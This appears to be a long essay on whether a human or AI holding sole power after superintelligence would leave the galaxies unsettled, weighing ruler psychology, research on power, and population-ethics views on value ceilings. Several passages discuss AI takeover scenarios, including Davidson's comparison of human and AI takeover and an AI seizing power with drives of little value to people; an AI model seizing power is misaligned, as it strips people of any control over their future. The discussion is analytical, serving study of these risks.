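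If the ruler has no use for the surplus, indifference alone gives them no reason to forbid settlement or to help with it. But if every machine that can build a probe obeys only the ruler, settlers need the ruler's permission, and ignoring their requests keeps the galaxies as empty as refusing them would. The galaxies may not stay empty, because the requests can continue for hundreds of millions of years, and a single careless approval could be impossible to reverse once the probes are on their way.

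A more careful ruler might keep the galaxies in reserve. Someone who expects to live for millions of years can't know what they will want later, and would find it hard to recover a galaxy after giving it away. Since delay loses so little of the endowment, the ruler can put off the decision for a very long time. But this reason to wait weakens as the ruler learns what they want.

Fear of rivals is a stronger motive. *Why might the future be good?* points out that if a group with different aims spreads through the universe, people who care about the long run will compete with it for resources or join with others to stop it. A ruler who wants only a quiet life around one star has less at stake in distant galaxies, but still has to worry that the group's descendants will come back with the resources of a thousand galaxies.

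The expansion of space puts most of those descendants out of range. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are today, has to cover both the trip out and any return. So settlers who go more than half that far, or 8.25 billion light years, can never get back, and neither can anyone or anything they send. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, seven eighths of the affectable universe, or about 17.5 billion galaxies, lies beyond the halfway mark. A frightened ruler could give those galaxies away without ever having to face the people who took them.

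The settlers might break their word and stop at a nearer galaxy. Police probes of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe could guard against that, and Forethought suggests that superintelligence may make unbreakable contracts possible. If so, fear justifies closing at most an eighth of the endowment. But a frightened ruler might close more, because a ruler who gains nothing from settlement has reason to refuse it over even a slight doubt about the contracts or the cosmology.

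A ruler who didn't fear other people could still keep them out of space because of doctrine. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't much value but a minority values highly, and a sole ruler could do this without a vote. If the doctrine were that people belong on Earth, nobody would leave. A ruler with a narrower doctrine, that only biological people should exist, could allow settlement everywhere and still prevent most of what others would want to do there. On Bostrom's figures, this rule would reduce the number of lives the endowment could support from 10^58 to 10^35.

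Rigid beliefs would not necessarily keep this ruler from reaching the stars, even if they made past regimes fall behind in science. This ruler starts out with superintelligent AI and has no competitors. The ruler could also change their mind, but some arguments might take them millions of years to appreciate. Forethought compares persuading someone with such arguments to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An immortal ruler would have enough time, but might not want to spend it on arguments against their own beliefs.

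Reverence for untouched nature is the most durable motive for leaving the cosmos unused. Forethought mentions that some groups may want to preserve especially beautiful regions of the cosmos, and that nature may have value apart from any benefit to anyone. If the ruler cares only about the most beautiful regions, settlers can have the rest. But a ruler could also want as much wilderness as possible, and each galaxy left alone would then add as much value as the one before. This want has no limit, and satisfying it requires leaving the galaxies alone. The universe can therefore stay empty even if the argument's second premise, that the ruler's aims are limited, is false.

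A ruler who loves empty galaxies is also much harder to bargain with. They lose something they care about whenever people settle one, and they already own all the wilderness that anyone could offer in exchange. An indifferent ruler loses nothing by giving a galaxy away, and a frightened one might accept a good enough guarantee of safety.

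## Would the person who gains sole power be unusual?

Someone who seized control of the world would probably be more ambitious and domineering than most people. Ambition would give the ruler uses for distant galaxies. A desire to dominate others wouldn't, because the ruler would need to keep those people nearby, but it might make the ruler unwilling to let anyone leave. Someone who gained the same power through election or inheritance could be much more ordinary.

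### Who would try to take over?

In his 2025 essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson points out that people vary enormously in kindness, and that those willing to take over the world are unlikely to be typical. He expects them to have more of the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people. The winner might be a self-obsessed person who takes power for themselves and a small group. They could also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely of an AI.

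It is hard to infer from these traits how much of the universe the ruler would want. Davidson argues that whether someone seizes power depends only partly on their long-term goals. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with the whole world's resources, so people who would take over differ from those who wouldn't mainly in how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom. Seizing power is therefore strong evidence that the ruler has few scruples, but much weaker evidence of what the ruler wants.

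But a takeover is also a gamble, and people with limited wants have little reason to take it. A ruler with ten star systems to lose would need to be nearly certain of winning everything if their utility saturates, but would accept about a one-in-twenty chance if it is logarithmic. Similarly, a comfortable billionaire or general with satiable wants already has most of what they want, and would risk all of it in a coup.

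This effect could be strong. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people could attempt a takeover and 900 of them have satiable wants. If 1% of those 900 try, and 20% of the other 100 do, 9 of the 29 people who try will have satiable wants. The second premise, that the ruler's aims are limited, would then hold for about 31% of those who try, although it holds for 90% of those who could.

People with modest wants might still seek sole power. A dictator who expects to be killed after losing office might gamble on total control just to stay alive. Someone else might take over because they fear that a worse person is about to. And if superintelligent AI made success almost certain, even people with very little to gain might try.

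Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that people overestimate how much worse than average such a person would be, because every nation is inclined to see its enemies' leaders as evil in every respect. Reaching the top of an autocratic state takes great competence, so most of the selection must be for competence. Habryka's guess is that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. Narrowing Russia's population of roughly 145 million to one person takes about 27 halvings, and narrowing it to the most evil tenth takes only a little over three of them.

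One commenter replied that competence and character can't be separated so neatly. People get to the top of a pecking order through skill at stopping rivals from organising, and some of that skill may consist of traits that are unpleasant in themselves. Stalin, for example, prevented a palace coup by being paranoid.

A similar dispute followed *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a May 2026 reply to Habryka. It argues that cruel people are over-represented in power because people seeking it often have to choose between hurting someone and losing an opportunity, and kind people lose those opportunities. A commenter objected that this confuses being willing to hurt people with enjoying it. The commenter pointed out that baseball players have to run, but someone who loves running above all else will choose another sport, and time spent running takes away from batting practice. Likewise,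 a sadist may waste effort defeating opponents who don't matter and get a reputation that puts off allies. The commenter accepted that sadists might seek power as an outlet for their sadism.

The objection is much weaker when applied to ambition. A person who wants power for its own sake wastes no effort by pursuing it, and has a reason to continue after others would have retired. So even if the climb to power doesn't favour cruelty, it probably favours people who are slow to decide they have enough.

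### How far do a power-seeker's wants reach?

Someone reluctant to settle for less than a country, or a planet, does not necessarily want ten billion galaxies. A commenter under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought that people, and especially power-seekers, rarely have strong preferences about what happens in other galaxies. The commenter argued that a dictator would have to care about places he will never see to make the whole universe bad, and that people so ambitious are seldom philosophical enough to do so. The commenter therefore expected conditions to be worst where the dictator could watch, somewhat better where his messages could easily reach, and pretty good for everyone further away.

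Distance makes most forms of domination pointless. An order to someone on the far side of the Milky Way would take tens of thousands of years to arrive, and the reply would take just as long. Other people's love, fear and admiration are worth having only if the ruler experiences them, and one person can pay attention to only so many people. Even a very vain ruler might be satisfied with a few billion subjects around a single star.

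But the commenter's picture assumes that people live in those distant galaxies. Another commenter asked why a power-seeker would allow that. In the same position, this commenter would send self-copying probes to convert all reachable matter into whatever form stores energy best, in order to survive as long as physics permits, and would leave none of it for other people. A ruler would have reason to do this just to stay alive, even with no opinion about how strangers in other galaxies should live.

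Habryka's essay is about what a bad ruler would want in much better conditions than any ruler has known. "Coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, and it originally referred to humanity as a whole. One person's CEV is roughly what they would want if they knew all the facts they cared to know, had become wiser, and no longer had to fight to keep their position. Habryka thinks the great majority of people, including most dictators, would then want a world full of happy and fulfilled beings. Putin has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty that he shares with most of humanity.

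On this view, little of the cosmos would be used for cruelty, because the desire for it doesn't grow with the resources available. Someone who hates Bob could torture him on Earth forever, which would be terrible, but few people would want to create trillions of copies of Bob and torture them too. One reply disagreed, arguing that a person with an obsessive hatred might find no amount of suffering enough, and that once the original Bob could suffer no more, the only way to add to the suffering would be to make more Bobs.

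Habryka seemed to imagine a dictator surrounded by a small zone of terror, with a vast, free civilisation beyond it. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objected that a selfish dictator's wish for other people to exist might be as limited as his wish to torment them. The dictator might store most of the resources within reach to prolong his own life, and keep only "a small bubble of activity" around himself. The terror and the flourishing would then be similar in scale, and nearly all attainable value would be lost.

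Habryka replied that almost everyone wants children and grandchildren, and that this alone would eventually fill the cosmos. That depends on how many children people want and how long they live. If people die and each couple has two children, the population never grows. If nobody dies, two children per couple would add ten billion people per generation to a society that began with ten billion. That would crowd the solar system within a few centuries or millennia, but it is far too slow to fill the galaxies. With three children per couple, each generation would be 1.5 times as large as the last. At ten billion people per star, the descendants would need all 10^22 stars after about 125 generations, or less than 4,000 years, and after that only the speed of light would limit their expansion.

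If people live as long as they like, a kindly ruler who wants to keep everybody at home would have to limit births and forbid departures for billions of years. That would be difficult, but it would be easier if the population preferred small families or if the ruler had designed people to want no children.

Other replies described rulers who are never satisfied. One commenter thought Putin might find the reachable universe too small and seek influence beyond it, because people with grandiose personalities don't stop to ask whether they have enough. Another expected narcissists to seek ever more extravagant sources of admiration. Rulers like these would probably use the galaxies, even if only to build monuments.

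At the other extreme, Habryka accepts that some people would not care about the cosmos at all and would want to live out their lives in peace and then die. Habryka hopes they would hand the universe to someone who does care, and concedes that if they didn't, the future would be worth close to nothing in cosmic terms. The argument that a ruler with limited wants would leave most of the cosmos unused depends on a ruler like this, whom Habryka presents as an exception.

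The May reply adds people who are not cruel but would destroy what makes the future valuable. A ruler might decide that death gives life meaning and make everyone mortal and of average intelligence. Another might conclude that life is suffering and end it, or that intelligence is a blight on nature. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* suggests that there are enough such people to worry about. Convictions like these can easily leave a universe empty, and making the ruler comfortable would not satisfy them.

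*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers some evidence on how common grand and terrible aims are. It reports a survey of 1,084 people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, in which 11–14% in each country agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the wicked. The shares are suspiciously similar for such different countries, so some of these respondents may have been joking or careless. People can also want a hell to exist without wanting it to be as large as possible. Habryka adds that most people who seem fanatical are following those around them and soften when their surroundings change, but a sole ruler would be free to choose their surroundings.

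An AI that seized power might have very different wants. Davidson expects companies to train future systems largely on automated tasks, which could give them a drive to make steady progress, solve hard problems and use resources well. An AI with those drives would be unlikely to leave galaxies unused, but Davidson worries that it would do something with the future that has little value to people.

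### Does secure power make people better?

Even if selection favours bad people, they might not stay bad. Davidson himself points out that people with dark-triad traits often behave badly because it gets them something. A world leader with very advanced technology and plenty of everything has less to gain from mistreating people, so a human ruler might act more morally after the takeover. Habryka makes a similar case. Putin probably doesn't enjoy rigging elections, but a dictator who depends on a small circle of supporters has to pay off cronies and crush rivals whether he likes it or not.

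In a 2026 online debate over whether powerful AI would be safer in one person's hands or in many people's, the optimists argued that secure power makes people better. They pointed out that every past ruler could be overthrown, that many risked torture or death for themselves and their families, and that their advisers were afraid to tell them the truth. With a loyal superintelligence, they argued, a ruler would be secure and hear honest criticism. Fear and rivalry would fade over decades or centuries, and even mild goodwill would come to guide more of what the ruler did. One commenter under *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* argued that callous people won't want to start caring, but they will want to go on living and thinking, and their habitual angry and defensive thoughts should become rarer as their life of pressure recedes into the past.

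The optimists thought it very unlikely that anyone would keep Earth in conservative stasis, leave the rest of the universe empty, and never change their mind about such an unimaginative future. Habryka also argues that stagnation would not last without deliberate effort, because over millennia a ruler would keep making small improvements to their own intelligence and would have no reason to reverse them.

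Critics replied that comfort makes people complacent. People often make moral progress because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler with perfect health and entertainment may never feel that anything has. One critic imagined giving the power to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for, faces only the difficulties they request, and matures only if they ask to. Nobody would expect this child to grow into the best version of themselves. The expectation that every ruler would end up wanting a universe full of adventure may also just reflect the taste of the person who holds it, much as a Christian might find it hard to imagine people who never turn to God.

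The disagreement matters a great deal for the fourth premise, that the arrangement lasts. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that the ruler decides to open the galaxies to settlement. The average wait is then a million years, which would lose only about 0.02% of the endowment, and the chance that the galaxies are still closed after ten million years is about 0.005%. If the yearly chance stays at about this level, the optimists are right that almost nothing is lost.

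But the ruler could do something irreversible first. They might remove their own capacity for boredom, design a people who never want to leave, or make their present views permanent. If the yearly chance of such a step is ten in a million, the chance that the ruler opens the galaxies first is only one in eleven, or about 9%. So the outcome depends on which of two rare decisions is more likely, and nobody has data on either.

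A person could also become wiser about everything except their own aims. One commenter on Habryka's essay thought it fairly likely that Putin would gain intelligence and information without ever examining his values. Another expected that he wouldn't change his mind on important matters or make himself more intelligent, because people dislike hearing that their convictions are wrong. This commenter suggested that he might never even launch the probes. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* raises the related worry that malevolence and ideological fanaticism could survive a very long process of moral reflection.

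Safety from violence also wouldn't remove other anxieties. Many people in rich countries are physically secure and still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with this worry might shape the culture at home to protect their reputation, and might see independent settlements as places where people would tell unflattering stories. Distance ought to help, since nothing sent from the outer seven eighths of the affectable universe could ever reach Earth, but the ruler would still know that people were telling those stories.

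Some commenters on Davidson's essay argued that the world could recover more easily from a human takeover than from most AI takeovers, because people die, change their minds under outside influence and value other people's company. Davidson replied that anyone who seized power would ask the AI how to make it permanent.

### What experiments on power can tell us

Studies of how power changes people's concern for others have had mixed results. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review, collects evidence that powerful people feel less concern and compassion for others and are worse at reading their emotions. In an experiment using magnetic brain stimulation, people with more power showed less motor resonance, meaning that watching someone act did less to activate the pathways they would use to act themselves.

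*Epidemiology of compassion* describes a study by van Kleef and colleagues in which people with more social power felt less compassion for others. Compassion rose with the severity of the suffering among people with little power, but not among those with more. If power weakens a person's response to how badly someone suffers, it might also weaken a ruler's response to how many people there are, which is already weak in most people. But this is a single study, and it tested responses to severity, not to numbers.

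The harm largely disappears in studies of behaviour. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, on how a temporary feeling of power affects willingness to help others. It found no significant overall effect. In one version of the analysis, the estimate was −0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.10, so a modest reduction in helping and a slight increase are both possible. The effect varied with the type of appeal and with whether other people could see the behaviour.

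Some newer experiments found that power makes people more helpful. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), participants in powerful roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help when doing so would hurt their own reputation. Another study in the series used a dictator game, in which one person divides money with a recipient who has no say. Among its 150 participants, those who felt more powerful gave more, even though the giving was anonymous. The dictator game is the closest of all these designs to the position of a ruler who fears nobody, since the recipient can't retaliate and there is no reputation to protect. But it involves only a small sum and one recipient, and people who feel powerful may differ from others in ways unrelated to power.

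Evidence about wealth slightly supports the optimists' idea that good circumstances improve people. *Social class and prosociality* (2025) combined 1,106 results from 471 studies to test whether richer people help others less, because they depend on them less, or help more, because they can afford to. People of higher social class were slightly more generous and cooperative, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis*. But a slight difference between the poor and the comfortable is weak evidence that someone who owned everything would be exceptionally good.

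In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) suggest that the link between power and dishonesty may come more from the kind of people who seek power than from power itself. They ran five studies with 1,366 participants to separate the effects of having power from those of being a dominant person. They measured dishonesty in tasks with rewards at stake, willingness to excuse wrongdoing, and rule-breaking during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dominance predicted dishonesty more consistently than power did, and different kinds of power had inconsistent effects. Dominant people were also over-represented in positions of power.

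Another large review reached a similar conclusion. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), which summarises this meta-analysis of more than 400 studies led by Tyler Sabey, reports that power affects behaviour mainly by changing how people feel, and that it amplifies the traits they already have. Power might then make a kind ruler more generous and a domineering ruler more domineering. If so, the ruler's original character matters more, and neither "power corrupts" nor "power purifies" is a good general rule.

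None of this research applies well to a sole ruler. Experimenters typically create a sense of power by asking people to remember being in charge or by making them the boss in a short exercise, and afterwards the participants are equals again. Managers and officials have real power, but they answer to somebody and can lose their jobs. The studies also measure honesty, sympathy and small gifts, but almost never whether power makes people want more things or larger ones.

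Dictators are a closer comparison, but their behavior is hard to interpret. A commenter on Habryka's essay pointed out that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal and stranger as the checks on their power weakened. An optimist can answer that they never stopped fearing a coup, so their cruelty came from insecurity. No ruler in history has been truly safe from overthrow, so the historical evidence can't show which of them is right.

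### Rulers who didn't seize power

A person could also gain sole power without fighting for it. An elected president might be in office when the decisive AI arrives, an heir might take over from a founder, or a company might give one person control of its system. In the invented example of 1,000 people, a person chosen at random has a 90% chance of having satiable wants, compared with 31% for someone who attempts a takeover. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for a ruler who never sought the position.

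The third premise, that the ruler lets nobody else use the surplus, is also less plausible if the ruler wasn't selected for dominance. Such a person has less desire to control others and may let settlers leave if they ask. The argument needs a ruler who wants little but still keeps everyone else out. A ruler who fought for power is more likely to keep others out, but less likely to want little.

Hereditary rulers are the nearest historical comparison. The commenter who expected callous rulers to mellow looked at some who had lived fairly free of pressure, and judged that about half ruled well, while the rest came under the influence of the nobles around them and neglected everyone else. Another reader was suspicious of this account, because the tale of a just king deceived by wicked advisers is a stock story that serves kings' interests. An informal sample is weak evidence, but these failures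 are relevant because a ruler who cares mainly about a circle of friends has parochial aims that a single planet could satisfy.

Gratitude could have the same effect. *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) reports an experiment with 199 people in which those with power felt more grateful than those without it, which made them more willing to return favours. A ruler who owes the position to voters, engineers or a parent has people to thank, but one who took it by force may feel no such debt. Favours are owed to particular people, though, and repaying them all lavishly would take only a tiny share of one star's output.

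Security at AI companies may affect what kind of ruler is likely. A commenter on Davidson's essay imagined companies that, for safety, refuse to let their most capable models do AI research but fail to protect the files that contain those models. Power would then go to whoever was able and willing to steal from a large company or a government. If companies kept the files safe, the people in control would probably be much better.

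The line between seizing power and receiving it is not always clear. In the 2026 essay *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace argues that an authoritarian leader who understood what superintelligence could do would use the army and police to take over the project building it. Such leaders may be too proud to succeed, since someone who fires subordinates for bringing bad news will probably not solve a hard technical problem. But they can also hire well. Stalin backed Lysenko, whose false theories damaged Soviet agriculture, and he also hired the physicists who built the Soviet bomb. Decent experts might even help such a leader, for fear that an incompetent replacement would get everybody killed.

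A leader like this has come through a struggle for national power, which favours dominant people and makes them fear rivals. Going from ruling one country to ruling the whole cosmos might then involve little further risk, in which case it would not screen out people with limited wants. The argument fits a conqueror with boundless ambitions, or an ordinary person picked at random, less well than it fits an ageing autocrat who wants safety, deference and a prosperous homeland, and who has spent decades preventing anyone else from gaining an independent base of power.

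## Is anything lost if the rest of the universe stays empty?

Suppose an autocrat like this stays in power for billions of years, keeps everyone at home and never touches another galaxy. Whether that is a disaster depends largely on the first premise, that value is linear in resources. On several moral views the loss is small or zero, and on some of them an empty universe is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with a ceiling on value are linear in practice or have serious problems of their own. Their argument is much weaker if the small society is also nearly flawless.

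### Why value might add up across galaxies

The case for linear value starts from what philosophers call separability, the idea that distant places matter independently of each other. If a galaxy full of flourishing people is better than the same galaxy empty, it would be strange if this depended on events a billion light years away that those people will never hear about. Separability means that anyone comparing two futures can ignore whatever is the same in both.

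Two more premises then imply that total value grows roughly in proportion to the number of galaxies people settle. A galaxy adds as much value if it is settled second as if it is settled first, and every galaxy can add roughly the same amount because large regions of space have much the same contents.

A person can accept this without being a utilitarian of the usual kind. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe a family of moral views on which the value of a population is a sum over its members,

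V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + f(w₃) + …,

where each w is one individual's wellbeing over a lifetime. If f(w) is just w, this is total utilitarianism, on which only the total amount of wellbeing matters. If f(w) is w − c, a new life improves the world only when its wellbeing is above a critical level c. If f flattens as w rises, helping the worst-off counts for more. These views disagree about which lives are worth adding, but on all of them a population twice as large, with the same mix of lives, has twice the value.

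One odd result of rejecting separability is that whether it is good to settle a galaxy could depend on how happy people were in the Stone Age.

Even a strict total utilitarian might find extra galaxies less and less useful in practice, though. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers the goal of producing infinite value, if physics allows it. A civilisation with this goal would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would raise the chance of success by less than the last. But it would still have to use its resources for something very specific and unusual, which a ruler who only wanted comfort would have no reason to attempt.

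### Nobody there to miss out

The people who would have lived in the other galaxies never exist, so nobody is worse off without them. On person-affecting views, as the online introduction *Population Ethics* defines them, there is no reason to add happy lives for their own sake. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

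The philosopher John Broome shares this intuition but argues that it is mistaken. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), he points out how much ordinary thinking relies on it. When economists estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people who survive but almost never the survivors' later children and grandchildren, who soon outnumber them.

If the intuition is right, the ruler's subjects may lose something by having to stay at home, but the empty galaxies are no loss in themselves. Leaving them empty could even be better. Hardly anyone is neutral about creating miserable people, and if bad lives make a future worse while good lives add nothing to it, settling a galaxy can make the future worse but not better, apart from its effects on people who exist anyway.

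Broome's first objection applies to a galaxy as well as to a single child. Suppose the ruler could leave a galaxy empty, fill it with people whose lives are fairly good, or fill it with the same people living much better lives. If adding happy people makes no difference to how good the future is, both populated galaxies are exactly as good as the empty one, so they must be as good as each other. But the galaxy with the much better lives is plainly better, because the same people are all better off.

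A defender of the intuition can answer that the empty galaxy and the settled ones are incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Someone might see two very different careers this way, and a small pay rise in one wouldn't make it the better one. Similarly, making the settlers happier need not make the settled galaxy better than the empty one.

This answer has a problem that Broome calls greedy neutrality, in which a supposedly neutral addition of people cancels out a real harm. Suppose that settling the galaxy shortens the lives of people at home from 80 years to 60. Intuitively this is worse than leaving the galaxy empty, since it combines a harm with something neutral. In a second possible future, the settlers are only fairly happy and nobody at home loses any years. This future is not worse than the empty galaxy, because adding fairly happy people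 is neutral. If the settlers in the first future are so much happier that their gain outweighs the lost years, the first future is better than the second. So the first future can't be worse than the empty galaxy either.

The more people a choice adds, the more harm it can cancel in this way. Broome's example is climate change, which will kill huge numbers of people but will also alter the size of the population for centuries. On the incomparability view, it might be impossible to call climate change bad. Settling 10^22 stars instead of one would change the population far more, so on this view a ruler who settled the galaxies could do terrible things to ten billion subjects without making the future worse.

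Broome concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of wellbeing, above which an added life makes the world better and below which it makes the world worse. If that level doesn't change with the size of the population, value again grows in proportion to the number of people at a given level of wellbeing. Leaving galaxies empty would then lose an enormous amount of value, as long as the settlers' lives would be above the neutral level.

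People can still hold the incomparability view if they are willing to accept its drawback. The online essay *Puzzles for Everyone* defends total utilitarianism against the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who appealed to the neutrality intuition, by arguing that every view in population ethics has some ugly implication. That point applies equally to criticisms of neutrality. Moorhouse and MacAskill's reply doesn't apply to the incomparability view, because they consider only moral views that can rank any two futures, which MacAskill acknowledges is a very substantive assumption.

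Broome allows that the intuition may hold as a claim about duty. A couple may do nothing wrong by staying childless, even if having a child would make the world better. Similarly, a ruler might have no duty to fill the galaxies, even if doing so would make the future far better. The loss would be just as large, even if the ruler had no duty to prevent it. The argument is also harder to apply to the ruler's ban on settlement, because a couple's right to stay childless doesn't include a right to keep their neighbours from having children.

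### The average, and everyone already in it

On the average view, the best future is the one with the highest average wellbeing. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. Raising them all to 2 is then better than adding any number of new people at 1.5, even 10^50 of them. A ruler whose subjects are already as happy as people can be would seem to lose nothing by leaving the rest of the universe empty.

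But average wellbeing has to include everyone who has ever lived, and perhaps every animal that can feel. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Most of them had short lives, so their average wellbeing was probably close to zero. A small utopia may have too few people to raise the overall average much.

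Suppose common-sense utopia produces 10^18 lives, a settled cosmos produces Bostrom's 10^35 biological lives, and all these lives are equally good. If everyone else's wellbeing averages zero, the utopia achieves the following share of what the settled cosmos could achieve:

| Everyone else who counts | Common-sense utopia's share of the attainable value |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% |
| Past mammals, weighted by brain cells and lifespan (about 10^13) | 99.999% |
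| Past mammals, counted equally (6.6 × 10^17) | 60% |
| Past vertebrates, counted equally (5 × 10^20) | 0.2% |
| A hundred alien civilisations as large as the settled cosmos (10^37) | 1 part in 10^17 |

When the rest of the population is large enough, each new life changes the average by almost the same amount, so the average view ranks outcomes in nearly the same way as a linear one. Tarsney and Thomas prove this for the average view and several others, including variable-value views, on which each extra person adds less as the population grows. The size of the alien population is a guess, but the universe is at least 150 times as large as the part that people could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are out of reach.

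The resulting linear view has a critical level equal to the average wellbeing of everyone else. If distant aliens are much happier than settlers from Earth would be, settlement would lower the average, so on this view it is better to leave the galaxies empty.

Someone who favors the average view could count only the lives that people can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who both do this, and who know all the facts, can defeat each other's aims. Ann chooses first, between creating one person now with a wellbeing of 0 and creating one person later with a wellbeing of −1. Ben then chooses between creating three people later at 5 and creating one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, that person will be in the past when Ben chooses, so he will ignore them and create the one person at 6, which gives Ann a lower average than she could have had. She therefore creates the person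 at −1, whom Ben has to count, so that he will create the three at 5. By both their standards, this is worse than Ann's person at 0 together with Ben's three at 5.

### A ceiling on value

Many people doubt linear value mainly because of what it implies about gambles. Suppose that if a fair coin lands heads 73 times in a row, perfect societies fill all 10^22 reachable stars, and otherwise humanity dies out. On a linear view, this gamble is slightly better than a guaranteed paradise around one star. The implication also seems wrong at less extreme odds. A 1% chance of 200 such paradises, with extinction otherwise, would be twice as good as one paradise for certain.

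A person can believe the gamble is better and still think it wrong to take it, because of the risk to everyone alive. But MacAskill thinks something is wrong even with rating it so highly. A secure ruler can settle the galaxies without risking the paradise, so someone who would never take the gamble might still regard the empty galaxies as a terrible loss.

The usual way to avoid such gambles is to cap value, most naturally the value of the universe as a whole. Forethought replies that this makes little practical difference. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so anything people from Earth do changes the total only slightly, and over such a small change, value under a smooth cap still rises almost in proportion to what they add.

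This reply depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose other civilisations already have 10^24 flourishing star systems, and people from Earth can add anywhere from one to 10^22 more. If x is the total number of flourishing systems and value follows x/(x + 1), adding one system adds about 10^−22 as much value as adding all 10^22, as Forethought expects. But if value follows 1 − e^(−x), adding one system adds 63% as much value as adding them all, however many systems the others have, because this curve bends equally sharply everywhere relative to its slope. Strangely, this second curve also implies that nothing that happens on Earth, including the end of all misery, could make more than an unimaginably small difference to the value of a well-populated universe. But a small utopia would still achieve most of the difference that was possible.

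The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Forethought compares humanity's part of the universe to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this view, only what people do inside the bubble matters, however many other bubbles there are. If the ceiling is low enough, common-sense utopia comes close to it. If it is so high that even 10^22 stars would leave humanity far below it, value is nearly linear again.

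A low ceiling on humanity's contribution can favour plans that are worse for the universe by any reasonable standard. Suppose aliens are equally likely to have built ten flourishing galaxies or none. Under Plan A, people from Earth build five galaxies in either case, for a total of 15 if the aliens built ten and 5 if they built none. Under Plan B, people from Earth build none if the aliens built ten and 16 if they built none, for a total of 10 or 16. Plan B guarantees at least ten galaxies, while Plan A has only an even chance of reaching that number, and Plan B's best outcome is also better. But if five galaxies bring humanity more than halfway to its ceiling, Plan A ranks higher, because it is certain to make a substantial difference. Forethought considers this a major problem, and it applies to large and small societies alike.

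### One bad star in 10^22

A view with a low ceiling also needs a rule for combining good things with bad ones. Let g be the number of star systems that people use well, and b the number they use to create something equally bad, such as suffering as intense as the happiness elsewhere. Separate counting applies the curve to the goods and to the bads, then subtracts:

(1 − e^(−g)) − (1 − e^(−b)).

Joint counting subtracts the bad (b) from the good (g) before applying the curve, which gives 1 − e^(−(g − b)) when g is at least b. The table compares a society around one star with one that fills the reachable universe.

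| Share of resources put to bad use | One star, separate | 10^22 stars, separate | One star, joint | 10^22 stars, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10^22 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If goods and bads are counted separately, one bad star system is enough to spoil a civilisation of 10^22 systems, because the value of the goods has already reached its ceiling and can't make up for the bad. Forethought finds separate counting more natural and concludes that even with a low ceiling, a near-best future is very hard to achieve, because it would have to contain almost nothing bad.

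But this is an argument for staying small. If a society around one star puts a hundredth of its resources to bad use, it creates only a hundredth of a star system's worth of bads, and its score barely falls. A civilisation with the same failing across the whole reachable universe scores zero. On this formula, if one part in a million goes wrong wherever people settle, the best size for a civilisation is about 14 star systems. Even if only one part in 10^22 goes wrong, the best size is about 51. By this measure, a ruler who settled only that many systems and left the rest empty would be doing almost exactly the right thing.

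Joint counting treats large civilisations more favourably, but a tiny difference can decide the score. Suppose 10^22 star systems are exactly half good and half bad. The future then scores zero, the same as extinction. If one of the bad systems had been good instead, the future would score 0.86. Forethought finds it implausible that so small a change could turn a worthless future into a wonderful one. A small society doesn't have this problem, because with only one star, moving from zero to even 0.63 means turning everything bad in it into something good.

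These problems make a low ceiling harder to believe as a general theory, but they don't lower the value it assigns to a small, nearly flawless society. Moorhouse and MacAskill were asking whether a wide range of likely futures would be near the best, so it matters for their question that most large civilisations would do badly. But to show that common-sense utopia wastes almost everything, one has to argue against the low ceiling itself.

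It also matters whether there is a limit to how bad a future can be. Forethought thinks such a limit is implausible, because in a world already near it, it could be right to add any amount of suffering in return for a little happiness. But if value has an upper limit and no lower one, even a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a superb one, so extinction may look better than taking the risk. This could count for or against a permanent ruler, who might prevent or cause a disaster on a cosmic scale.

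A more recent proposal is Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney. As MacAskill summarises it, the value of a life depends partly on how many similar lives already exist, and near-duplicates add less and less. Forethought compares possible experiences to a landscape that a civilisation gradually lights up. Because the landscape is limited, total value is too, so a tiny chance of a vast future cannot be worth more than everything else.

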